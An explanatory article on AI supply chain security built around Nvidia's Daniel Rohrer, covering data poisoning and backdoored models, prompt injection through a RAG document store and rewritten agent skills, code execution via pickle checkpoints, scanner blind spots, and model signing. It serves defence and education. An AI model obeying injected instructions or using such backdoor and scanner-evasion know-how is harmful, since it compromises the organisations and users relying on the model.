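# Daniel Rohrer on AI model supply chain security and model provenance

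## What Daniel Rohrer has said about the AI supply chain

Daniel Rohrer is vice president of Product Security Architecture and Research at Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) most AI developers use to train and run their models. He joined the company as an intern more than 27 years ago. According to Nvidia's author page *Daniel Rohrer*, he has held technical and leadership posts in GPU software and kernel development. His job now covers the security of Nvidia's platforms and of AI models and agents, and he sits on the company's AI Ethics Review Committee.

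The AI supply chain consists of the datasets, models, and code libraries that an AI system's builder gets from others, and the sites that distribute them. Rohrer thinks these components pass from maker to user much as software does, so they need the care that security teams already give to software. In his view, users should know where a model or dataset came from, there should be controls along the way, and when one is compromised, the people who depend on it should be able to act fast.

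### From dataset to application

Suppose a washing machine maker wants a chatbot for its support page. It can't afford to build a language model from scratch, and it doesn't need to.

Elsewhere, a lab collects a large dataset of text from the web and trains a model on it, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the text well. The lab saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint and uploads it to a model hub, such as Hugging Face or Nvidia's NGC Catalog, where people can download it. A consultancy downloads the checkpoint, trains it a little further on transcripts of customer-service calls, which costs far less than starting over, and uploads the result under a new name. The washing-machine maker downloads that version, and its engineers put it into a web application and give it a store of product manuals to look things up in, an arrangement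 known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

An attacker can target every one of these steps. Someone who controls a few of the web pages that the lab collects can plant harmful examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can be used to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Nvidia's *Strength in Numbers* mentions a briefing on the poisoning of web-scale datasets that Nvidia hosted at the security conference Black Hat in 2023. The checkpoint is also a risk because files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them. On the hub, an attacker can take over a trusted publisher's account and swap the file, or publish a lookalike. The consultancy inherits any faults already in the model and can add another through the call transcripts.

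Rich Harang, a principal security architect at Nvidia, warned at Black Hat in 2024 that without fine-grained access control, an attacker can get text into a document store and use it to control the model's output (Nvidia, 2024).

The washing-machine maker sees almost none of this history. It has a file, a name and whatever the consultancy chose to write on the download page.

### The Techstrong.ai interview

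Rohrer's fullest statement on the subject is a video interview with Mike Vizard for the technology site Techstrong.ai. The transcript is undated, but late 2023 is the best estimate. Rohrer mentions training that Nvidia gave at Black Hat "this year", which fits the two-day course that Nvidia (2023) described, though the company helped to run another in 2024. Vizard's interview with the security executive Stuart McClure, also titled *AI Leadership Insights*, appears to date from late 2023 as well, because McClure refers to a recent September and calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

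The interviewer, Vizard, raised the supply chain by asking what happens if something malicious gets into a model that is the parent of many others, and whether people should start "microsegmenting" their models, walling them off from one another as network engineers do with parts of a data centre. Rohrer wasn't sure he would go that far. He saw the scenario as a classic supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with one model and it "goes to 300 places". The figure of 300 is only an illustration. The attack spreads this way because the attacker tampers with the model once and every download copies the change.

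Rohrer said that he and others at Nvidia were talking with many industry peers about how to secure the supply chain. Even if the chain is not necessarily secure, he wants clear provenance, a record that runs from "this dataset to this model, to this retrained model".

Defenders can find retrained versions of a model only through the links in that record, which show that one model descends from another. Suppose that 40 of the 300 places hold the original checkpoint unchanged and 260 hold retrained versions of it. Defenders can easily find the 40 by searching for the original's hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file), which is the same for every identical copy. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the hash, so that search misses the other 260.

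Rohrer argued that with such a record, people could respond to a bad model much as they respond to a patch for OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. When its developers announce a flaw, security teams look up which of their machines run the affected version and update them.

The comparison works better for finding the problem than for fixing it. A fix to OpenSSH may change a few lines and leave the program's behavior otherwise the same, but a poisoned model has no faulty line to change. The lab may have to clean its data and train the model again. The consultancy would then have to redo its own retraining, and the washing-machine maker would have to test the result. The software process also relies on a shared catalogue of flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. A post on Rich Harang's Nvidia author page is titled *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks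 and Apps, Not AI Models*. On that view, a poisoned model would not get its own CVE number, and defenders would need another way to identify it to one another.

Rohrer acknowledged to Vizard that very large models are costly to retrain and that the best way to remove data they have already learned from is still unsettled, though he expects this to be easier with smaller models. In the meantime, he would rely on guardrails, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. He compared them to a web application firewall. If fixing a flaw would take the site down for three days and cost revenue, the operator can first update the firewall to block the specific malicious traffic, then fix the flaw properly. He mentioned Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and noted that there are others. He also favoured layering the checks, with fast, lightweight ones first and a language model that filters for toxicity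 after them.

Guardrails can give defenders more time in this way only against harm that somebody can describe. A firewall rule has to specify what to block, and defenders who have learned that a model contains a backdoor may not know what triggers it.

Asked at the end for his best advice, Rohrer talked about data more than models, saying to "manage your data and secure your datasets". He said people should know where their datasets are, clean them up, and handle them as they would source code. He pointed out that no sensible team puts arbitrary code from the web into the automated pipeline that builds and tests its product without some stages of observation first. For the consultancy in the example, that would mean keeping the call transcripts in fixed versions, recording who added what, and looking over each new batch before training on it. The comparison with source code becomes less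 useful as datasets get bigger. Nobody reads a web-scale dataset the way a programmer can read a fifty-line change, so observation there has to rely on samples and automated filters, and a careful poisoner will write examples that get past both.

Rohrer touched on the checkpoint file itself once. He said there were great open-source toolkits for "measuring for bad model files" that might harm a system, but he did not name any or explain what makes a file bad.

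### Old practice and new attacks

Rohrer's argument depends on a premise he stated near the start of the interview, that much of what security people have learned over 20 or 30 years applies to AI. For example, a model still needs limits on who can use it and what they can see through it, as well as protection against floods of requests that could take it down. He told Vizard that his team wanted to condense that experience so that an AI team could learn it in three to six months instead of several decades. He had made a similar point about ethics in April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a large annual security conference in San Francisco now called RSAC. By then he was dealing with Nvidia's legal and ethics teams more than ever. TechTarget's *RSAC panel warns AI poses unintended security consequences* (2023) reports him saying that the habit of weighing risks against harms carried over very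 well.

Rohrer did describe data poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection as new attacks. Prompt injection means feeding a model text that makes it do what an attacker wants. A few minutes later he sounded less sure that much had changed. He compared prompt injection to wording a phishing email to get past a mail filter, which is often a machine-learning model itself, and said such contests had gone on for decades. Perhaps the fairest way to reconcile these remarks is to say that the attacker's aim is old but the target is new, since nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a program.

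At RSAC 2025, Rohrer described what happens when he brings data scientists and security people together. The security people raise "control and data plane separation", the principle of keeping the channel that carries instructions apart from the one that carries content. The data scientists answer that the model doesn't work like that at all. They are right, because a language model normally takes in both as one stream of text. ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort* (2025) quotes him offering this as an example of a conversation that adds value, which it surely is. But it also challenges the premise more than he seems to have intended, because this well-tried principle doesn't apply inside the model, and any separation has to come from the software around it.

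### Whole systems and single tasks

At the 2023 panel, Rohrer complained that there was too much emphasis on the model and too little on the system that contains it, TechTarget reported. Two years later he argued that organisations would have to evaluate entire AI systems. He was particularly worried about agentic AI, in which a model takes actions through other software, and "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to only some of their internal sub-networks. He said both are harder to assess, so the people who deploy them have to keep checking that they can still predict what the system will do.

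Rohrer's remedy was to limit a model to the task it is needed for. He told the 2025 panel that people complain when a model does something horrible, but that a general-purpose model is meant to do "3,000 things" and he needs only one of them for a given system. ITPro quotes him as saying he can force the model to do that one thing "very specifically and very narrowly". He had made a similar point in the Techstrong.ai interview, where he said that a chatbot on a product website doesn't need to answer questions about holidays on an Italian lake. He thinks it is better still to use a model that was never trained on the unwanted material.

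These remarks imply that inspecting a single component can achieve only so much. In the chatbot example, suppose the consultancy's checkpoint passes every test: it contains no code, a valid signature shows who published it, and its provenance is complete. The engineers then connect it to the customer database so that it can look up orders, and they add posts from a users' forum to the document store. An attacker writes a forum post containing instructions, and the model obeys them even though nothing is wrong with the checkpoint.

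John Flynn, vice president of security and privacy at Google DeepMind, gave the same panel some evidence of this gap. His team ranks models by how well they resist attacks such as prompt injection, and has found discrepancies between those rankings and the models' risks after release. Flynn said the synthetic test doesn't always match what happens once a model is inside an application that lets it call other functions. ITPro gives no figures for the size of the discrepancies.

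Narrowing a model's job doesn't stop a backdoor whose trigger and effect both fall within the permitted task. If a particular serial number makes a washing machine chatbot tell customers that they can open the machine without unplugging it, a filter for off-topic answers won't catch the response, because it is still about washing machines. A record of where the model came from helps guard against backdoors that confinement misses.

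The panel also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rohrer said he was comfortable with any timeline for it, as long as his ability to measure what AI systems can do and his ability to control them moved together.

### Industry work, and what he has left to others

In 2024 Rohrer stood for the board of OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source projects. In his statement in OASIS Open's *OASIS Board Candidate* (2024), he cited his work on AI security, training and open-source tools, and a deep interest in bringing security people together with ethicists and social scientists. OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Elects New Leaders to its Board of Directors* (2024) announced on 24 June that members had elected him to a two-year term ending in 2026. Neither document mentions model provenance, although OASIS also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry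 group that has published guidance on signing models.

Most of his other appearances were not directly about the supply chain. Nvidia's *A Mighty Meeting* announced him for the keynote panel on AI safety at the 2024 RSA Conference. That August he spoke at Black Hat on securing AI data centres, in a session hosted by Trend Micro, a security company. In 2025, besides the main RSAC panel, he was due to speak on a second panel at a lunch given by Check Point, another security company, with speakers from Amazon's cloud business and the cloud-security firm Wiz, according to Nvidia (2025). Two posts on Nvidia's developer blog carry his name. One answers common questions about RAG, and the other covers security for edge computing, where organisations process data at remote sites instead of a central data centre.

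He also recorded a conversation for the security publication Dark Reading with Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, about confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia describes this technique as protecting data and model weights while the hardware is processing them. Before sending anything sensitive to a machine, the owner of the data or model can request hardware-backed evidence that the machine is in the expected state. This protects the last stage of the supply chain, where a company runs its model on someone else's computers. It does not protect the earlier stages, so a checkpoint that has already been poisoned will still run in the protected environment.

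Rohrer has spoken about provenance, quick repair, the handling of datasets, guardrails and the testing of whole systems, but his remarks are few and mostly general. His known public remarks do not mention pickle, model signing or software bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a program's components) by name. Nvidia's work on those comes from the company and its staff, and it would be a mistake to read their technical choices into his interview. The same goes for Harang's advice on document stores and for garak, an open-source tool that the Nvidia researchers Leon Derczynski and Erick Galinkin demonstrated at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Garak ran just under 120 kinds of attack against a model and reported which ones worked.

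## Model files that can run code when opened

The washing-machine maker's engineers have to load the consultancy's checkpoint before they can test it. If the file uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, loading it runs a small program stored inside it. An attacker who has added a step to that program can run code on the engineers' machine, usually before the model produces any output. Rohrer was probably thinking of files like this when he mentioned toolkits for finding bad files.

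Security people have warned about pickle for years, but it is still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 10,023 repositories (the folders in which publishers share their models) on Hugging Face, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI had published some of these repositories, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Some may also offer a copy in a safer format, so fewer users may load a pickle than these figures suggest.

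### How pickle rebuilds an object

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects, which can be anything from a date to a whole model. To save an object, pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order and keeps the unfinished pieces in a pile called a stack. Most instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering several pieces into a list.

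Two of them matter more for security. GLOBAL tells Python to fetch a function or class by name, and REDUCE tells it to call a function that is already on the stack. This harmless 29-byte pickle file uses both:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

Python reads it as follows:

1. The letter `c` stands for GLOBAL. Python fetches `print` from its built-in functions and puts it on the stack.
2. The bracket marks a place on the stack, and `S'hello'` puts the word "hello" above the mark.
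3. The letter `t` bundles everything above the mark into a set of inputs.
4. The letter `R` stands for REDUCE. Python takes the function and the inputs off the stack and calls `print` with "hello", so the word appears on the screen.
5. The full stop ends the program. Python hands back whatever is on top of the stack, which here is an empty value, because `print` doesn't return anything.

The file was valid even though it contained no saved object. Programmers can define their own classes, and pickle has no built-in way to rebuild every one, so it lets a class specify a function to call and the inputs to give it. Girnus (2025) points out in *CVE-2025-23298* that this is a feature of pickle, not a bug. But an attacker can use it to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

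### What PyTorch does with a checkpoint

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch, the dominant library for training AI models, adopted pickle as its official model format in 2018. A PyTorch checkpoint is usually a zip archive that contains a pickle file and the raw bytes of the weights. The function `torch.load` opens the archive and runs the pickle. In a harmless checkpoint, the pickle calls a few PyTorch functions to turn the raw bytes into tensors (tables of numbers), then collects them under their names.

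PyTorch can't block every function call in a checkpoint, because harmless checkpoints also call functions. Since version 2.6, it has instead defaulted to a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which allows calls only to functions on an approved list. This mode would block the call to `print`.

An approved list can also block harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a research tool that creates a separate list for each AI library, but the tool still failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, about 20%. Developers who run into such errors are tempted to turn the restriction off. Liu and colleagues found that Nvidia's NeMo, a framework for building language and speech models, had turned it off for all its users by setting `weights_only` back to `False`.

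They also reported two ways that loading a NeMo model could run a pickle. Nvidia fixed one and put the other on a register of accepted risks, to review after a year. It agreed that the second problem was real but said it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

### A format with no place for a function call

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that people could share weights without sharing code. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which describes the tensors in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and then only raw numbers.

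Suppose a model has a single tensor called `w`, a two-by-two table of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the data takes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header could be:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This gives the type of number, the shape of the table, and where its data starts and ends. The file is 81 bytes long, with 8 bytes for the header's length, 57 for the header itself and 16 for the data. (The official library also pads the header with a few spaces.) Before using the table, the library calculates the data's size from the shape and number type, and checks that the result, 16 bytes, matches the distance between the start and end offsets.

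The safetensors format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL or REDUCE. If an attacker changes the name `w` to `print`, the user gets a table called "print". If the attacker overwrites the 16 bytes with program code, the user gets four strange numbers. The header can also hold free-text notes, which the safetensors library treats only as text. The format doesn't show whether the weights contain a backdoor, which can be stored in a safetensors file as easily as in a pickle.

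In March 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face and two AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity. One of the more serious was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could make a file that one program read as a safetensors model and another as a different model in a different format. Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems, including this one. It left the other, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

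The auditors also found that Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors loaded the original file using `torch.load` without restrictions. Anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint to make it safe would have run its code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that the three organisations used the audit to justify making safetensors their default format. Safetensors is now the default on the Hugging Face Hub. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which now holds its trademark and code repository. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) adds that its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may save models in this format.

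### The flaws in Transformers4Rec

Transformers4Rec is an Nvidia library for building recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. One of its functions restores a model and its training state from a checkpoint so that developers can resume training. In 2025, researchers at the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for finding and reporting software flaws, noticed that this function called `torch.load` without any safety setting.

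Peter Girnus and the team made a test checkpoint that ran a command of their choice before any weights had loaded. Code in such a file gets the same privileges as the program that loads it. Girnus described the result as root access, meaning full control of the machine, and noted that companies often run such programs with high privileges. If the program runs under a limited account, the attacker would get only that account's access.

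The team told Nvidia about the flaw in May 2025. Nvidia published a bulletin on 12 August for the flaw, CVE-2025-23298, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Nvidia's fix kept pickle but added a loading function that, like PyTorch's restricted mode, rebuilds only approved classes.

That December, Red Hot Cyber reported another flaw in the same library, in its training component. Nvidia patched a code-injection flaw in the library in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24162* (2026) records that in May Nvidia disclosed another unsafe load, in the function `Model.load`, and scored it 7.8.

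In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed CVE-2026-24232. In a short advisory, the Zero Day Initiative (2026) places the flaw in the same checkpoint function that Nvidia had repaired a year earlier, and credits a researcher known as Legoclones with finding it. The organization does not explain whether the first repair left a gap or a later change opened one.

Nvidia's description of the flaw and its severity score seem inconsistent. The description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *Improper Deserialization in NVIDIA Transformers4Rec Enables Code Execution* (2026), lists code execution, data tampering and information disclosure as possible effects. But Nvidia scored the flaw only 4.3, or medium, because it rated the effect on the secrecy and integrity of data as "none". The security firm Security Arsenal, in *CVE-2026-24232* (2026), gives it 7.8, which fits Nvidia's description better and matches Nvidia's score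 for the similar flaw in `Model.load`. Many security teams patch the highest-scoring flaws first, so a team that relied on Nvidia's score might have left this one for later.

### When the code is outside the weights

Some models need their own Python code, which is stored in the model repository with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports that several of NeMo's tools for importing models had this option permanently set to `True`. Importing a model from Hugging Face with these tools would therefore run any Python code that came with it, without warning, whatever format the weights were in.

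Cherny, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, reported this in September 2025, and it became CVE-2025-33236 the following February. Nvidia's description, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026), refers only to "malicious data" that could cause code injection and does not mention the setting, so the detailed explanation comes from Cherny alone. Both accounts give the flaw a score of 7.8. Nvidia fixed it and nine other flaws in NeMo 2.6.1, according to a summary of its bulletin in the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2026).

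Code can also get in through a model's settings, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described in January 2026. NeMo's model files bundle the weights with a text file of settings, which NeMo passed to Hydra, a configuration library from Meta. The developers wanted Hydra to build the parts of the model that the settings named. But Hydra would call any Python function named there, with any inputs given there, so an attacker could do with a text file what the 29-byte pickle does.

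Unit 42 found the same mistake in a library from Salesforce and in one by researchers at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Both libraries work only with safetensors. The second could take its settings from the free-text notes in the safetensors header. The safetensors library read those notes as text and ran nothing, as designed, but the program that received the text treated it as instructions.

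Nvidia fixed its version, CVE-2025-23304, in NeMo 2.3.2. NeMo now compares each name in the settings with an approved list, then checks what Python fetched under that name. Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020, but by December 2025 it had found no attacks using this flaw or the other two. It also thought PyTorch's approved list should stop a malicious pickle inside a NeMo file. That seems to conflict with what Liu and colleagues found, unless Nvidia had changed the setting in the meantime.

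Hugging Face's Transformers library had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-4372. The security company Pluto found that one field in a model's settings file could make Transformers download and run an attacker's code even when `trust_remote_code` was `False`. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the patch. The number of exposed machines must be far smaller, because the attack works only where the optional `kernels` package is installed, and one machine can account for many downloads.

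Cherny found that PyTorch's restricted mode limits which functions a pickle can call but doesn't check a tensor's claimed size against the data in the file. A false size can let a program read and write memory outside the tensor, which Cherny says an attacker could use to run code. Cherny reported the problem in December 2025, and the PyTorch security team closed the report as out of scope. The safetensors library once had a related flaw, because it didn't compare the offsets in the header with the amount of data in the file, but Hugging Face fixed it after the 2023 audit.

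The usual advice to choose safetensors over pickle still seems right. Developers can fix a library that mishandles settings, which protects everyone who updates, but they can't fix pickle in the same way because legitimate files depend on its ability to call functions. However, a safe format protects only the step that reads the weights, so users still have to keep the surrounding libraries up to date.

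### What file scanners catch

Many users can't choose the format, because the model they want exists only as a pickle. Before opening it, they can run a scanner that reads the pickle's instructions without carrying them out and looks for suspicious functions. Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan on the files on its site.

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners in 2025: PickleScan, the open-source ModelScan, Hugging Face's online version of PickleScan, and an online service from the security company Protect AI. They first identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks could run a pickle while loading a model, then made a file with an obviously malicious command for each. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22, and the best only partly handled the other three.

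In a second test, the researchers collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse and put each into an ordinary pickle file, which all the scanners could read. Protect AI's service did best, missing 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

The researchers went looking for blind spots, so these figures don't measure the share of real malicious files that scanners miss. An attacker who copies an old, well-known method is much more likely to get caught, and Protect AI has since updated its scanner. But the results do show that in 2025 a clean scan was weak evidence that a file was free of a skilled attacker's code.

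Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about 25%. Hugging Face had marked 21 files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution" out of 8,859 pickle-based files with a scan result. The danger, which Liu and colleagues also raise, is that people stop reading warnings when a third of files carry one.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle's instructions and judges each function by how the file uses it, since a function with a risky-looking name may have a legitimate use in rebuilding a model. On a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues assembled the collection themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so DITTO may do less well against attacks its designers haven't seen.

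Cherny recommends loading untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and never on a machine that holds passwords or keys for live systems. A publisher's signature could help the washing-machine maker decide whether to open the consultancy's checkpoint. If its engineers opened it, they could load the pickle once in a sandbox, where any code in the file would have access to little worth stealing. They could then save the weights as safetensors and copy only the new file to the company's servers.

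## Signing models to verify their publisher and contents

Model signing lets the washing-machine maker's engineers check whether the checkpoint came from the consultancy and whether anyone has altered it since. The consultancy attaches a cryptographic signature to the model, and the engineers verify the signature after downloading the model and before opening it.

Nvidia uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the AI security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) described the signature format in June.

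*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS and lists Rohrer as one of five editors. CoSAI is an industry group that OASIS hosts. As an editor of a group paper, Rohrer may not agree with every line of it, but the role connects him to a signing proposal much more detailed than his general call for provenance.

### From three files to one signature

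To sign models, a publisher first creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it shares the public key so that others can check them.

Consider a toy model with three files. `weights.bin` contains only the word `hello`, in place of several gigabytes of numbers. `config.json` contains `{}`, and `vocab.txt` contains `abc`. The signing tool computes a hash of each file with SHA-256, a standard method that turns any file into 64 letters and digits. It then lists the results in a manifest, shown here with only the first eight characters of each hash:

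```
weights.bin   2cf24dba...
config.json   44136fa3...
vocab.txt     ba7816bf...
```

The tool signs this manifest with the private key. It puts the manifest, the signature and some material for checking them into a separate file, `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads alongside the model. The model's files don't change, so the method works with any format.

A user who downloads all four files runs the same tool. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with those in the manifest.

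Suppose an attacker changes one byte of `weights.bin` by capitalizing the first letter of its contents, so the file now contains `Hello`. The new hash begins with 185f8db3, which doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the signature covers the old manifest and would no longer be valid. Making a new signature that matches the publisher's public key requires the publisher's private key.

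An impostor could instead create a new pair of keys and use them to sign the altered manifest. The signature would be valid and all three hashes would match, so the model would pass the mathematical check. The user would catch the forgery only by comparing the signer with the expected publisher, so the tool requires users to specify whose key or identity they will accept.

Deleting a file also makes verification fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that removing the settings file from one of IBM's Granite models makes the tool report "Signature mismatch".

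Publishers could sign every file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. A single hash for the whole model would prevent that but would be slow for large models. With one hash per file, the tool can process several files at once, and a user who needs only the safetensors copy can check that copy alone.

The engineers should verify the checkpoint before converting it from pickle to safetensors, because the conversion produces a new file with a new hash, which the consultancy's signature doesn't cover. They could then sign the new file themselves for use inside the company.

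### Whose key it is

OMS lets the publisher choose what kind of key to use, and the choice determines whom the user has to trust.

A plain key has no name attached to it, so the washing-machine maker would need to get the consultancy's public key by a route an attacker doesn't control, perhaps along with the contract. If it took the key from the download page, an attacker who had replaced the model could have replaced the key as well.

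A certificate ties a key to a name. An organisation called a certificate authority usually checks the publisher's identity and signs the certificate, and the user trusts it to have checked properly. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then the user again needs a trustworthy way to get it. With a plain key or an ordinary certificate, the publisher has to protect a private key for years, because a thief could use it to sign malicious models.

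Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets publishers sign models without a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a key to that account. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log whose entries can't be deleted. With proof of that entry, a user can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

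Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer doesn't want to manage keys. But the user has to trust both Sigstore and the company that provides the login, and rely on the publisher to protect its account. Someone who hijacks the account can sign as the publisher. The false signature would appear in the public log, but that helps only if the publisher is watching it.

### Nvidia's signatures

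Two Nvidia security architects, Daniel Major and Martin Sablotny, led the model-signing project with Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer. The three also wrote both 2025 announcements with Google's Mihai Maruseac. Major's responsibilities at Nvidia include code signing, the older practice of signing software, according to Nvidia's *Daniel Major*. Sablotny also contributed to the CoSAI paper.

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The first stable release of the signing software came shortly afterward, so Nvidia presumably made the earliest signatures with a development version. Nvidia calls NGC the first major hub to offer signed models.

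A "Signed" badge on a model's page shows customers that it has a signature. To check the signature, they install the open-source tool, download the model and its signature, and get Nvidia's public certificate. They then run a single command, which prints "Verification succeeded" if everything matches. Under Nvidia's instructions, customers get the certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might replace both. A careful customer would compare the certificate with a copy from another source, then keep it for later checks.

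Nvidia illustrates the badge with the catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature shows that Nvidia published those files, but it doesn't show that they match the ones Meta released. The customer would need a signature from Meta to verify that.

In May 2026 Nvidia extended signing to agent skills, which are folders of instructions that teach an AI agent to use a particular tool. The same method works for skills because OMS can hash any file. An attacker who rewrites a skill could redirect the agent with instructions in plain English, without any malicious code. Nvidia scans each skill for hidden instructions and other problems before signing it. It also publishes a "skill card" that lists the skill's owner, dependencies and known risks.

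Nvidia describes skill signing as an experiment. Its sample command includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which makes the tool ignore any file that isn't in the manifest, so an attacker could add a file to the folder without causing verification to fail.

These checks apply to files on a disk and can't show that a cloud provider's computer later loaded the same files. Hardware attestation, part of the confidential computing that Rohrer discussed with Mark Russinovich, can help to show this. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each GPU has a built-in private key that software can't read. When a protected machine starts, it produces a signed report on the state of its GPU and main processor, and an Nvidia service compares the report with known-good values. If they match, the model's owner can send the key that decrypts the weights. If the owner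 verifies the model's signature before encrypting the model, only machines that pass attestation can run that copy. Attestation usually happens once, at startup, and doesn't mark the model's answers. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif states that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version.

### What a signature leaves unproved

If a lab unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data that gives it a backdoor, the lab can still sign the model, and the signature will be valid. A signature on a pickle file that contains malicious code can also be valid. Google says that users can rely on a signed model only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

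Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers secretly modified the company's software. The malicious code went unnoticed for months, partly because it carried a valid certificate. Pearcy recommends scanning models as well as signing them. HiddenLayer, which published the article, sells a scanner, but the advice is still sensible.

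CoSAI recommends that publishers sign models as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and release. Nvidia signs just before publication, so if someone altered a model before then and nobody noticed, it would get a genuine Nvidia signature.

CoSAI treats a signature as a way to tie a claim to a named party. The simplest claim is that these are the files the publisher released, but a publisher can also sign statements about how it made the model or how well the model did on a test. Users decide whose claims to believe and can stop trusting a publisher that makes a false one. But someone has to discover the false claim first, and a backdoor may go unnoticed until an attacker has used it.

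The paper overstates the benefits of signing in two places. It says that with signing, the risk of a hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". That is true only for users who verify the model against the right identity, and a compromised hub could still give them an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. It also says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This seems backwards, since a signature is good evidence that the publisher released a faulty model.

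### The fake privacy filter

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer's researchers found malware in a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The attacker had copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) notes that the fake page, unlike the original, told users to run a file called `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

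The `loader.py` script printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which downloaded a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, without verifying anything. On Windows machines, this eventually installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated, following one of two patterns. There may therefore be far fewer victims than downloads. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

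Signing alone would probably not have stopped this attack. The attacker could have signed the repository as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid because Open-OSS did publish those files. Google has tested automatically signing models on its own hub, Kaggle, with the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. But people who hadn't noticed that Open-OSS wasn't OpenAI might also have missed the name on the signature, and a "signed" label could have made the fake more convincing.

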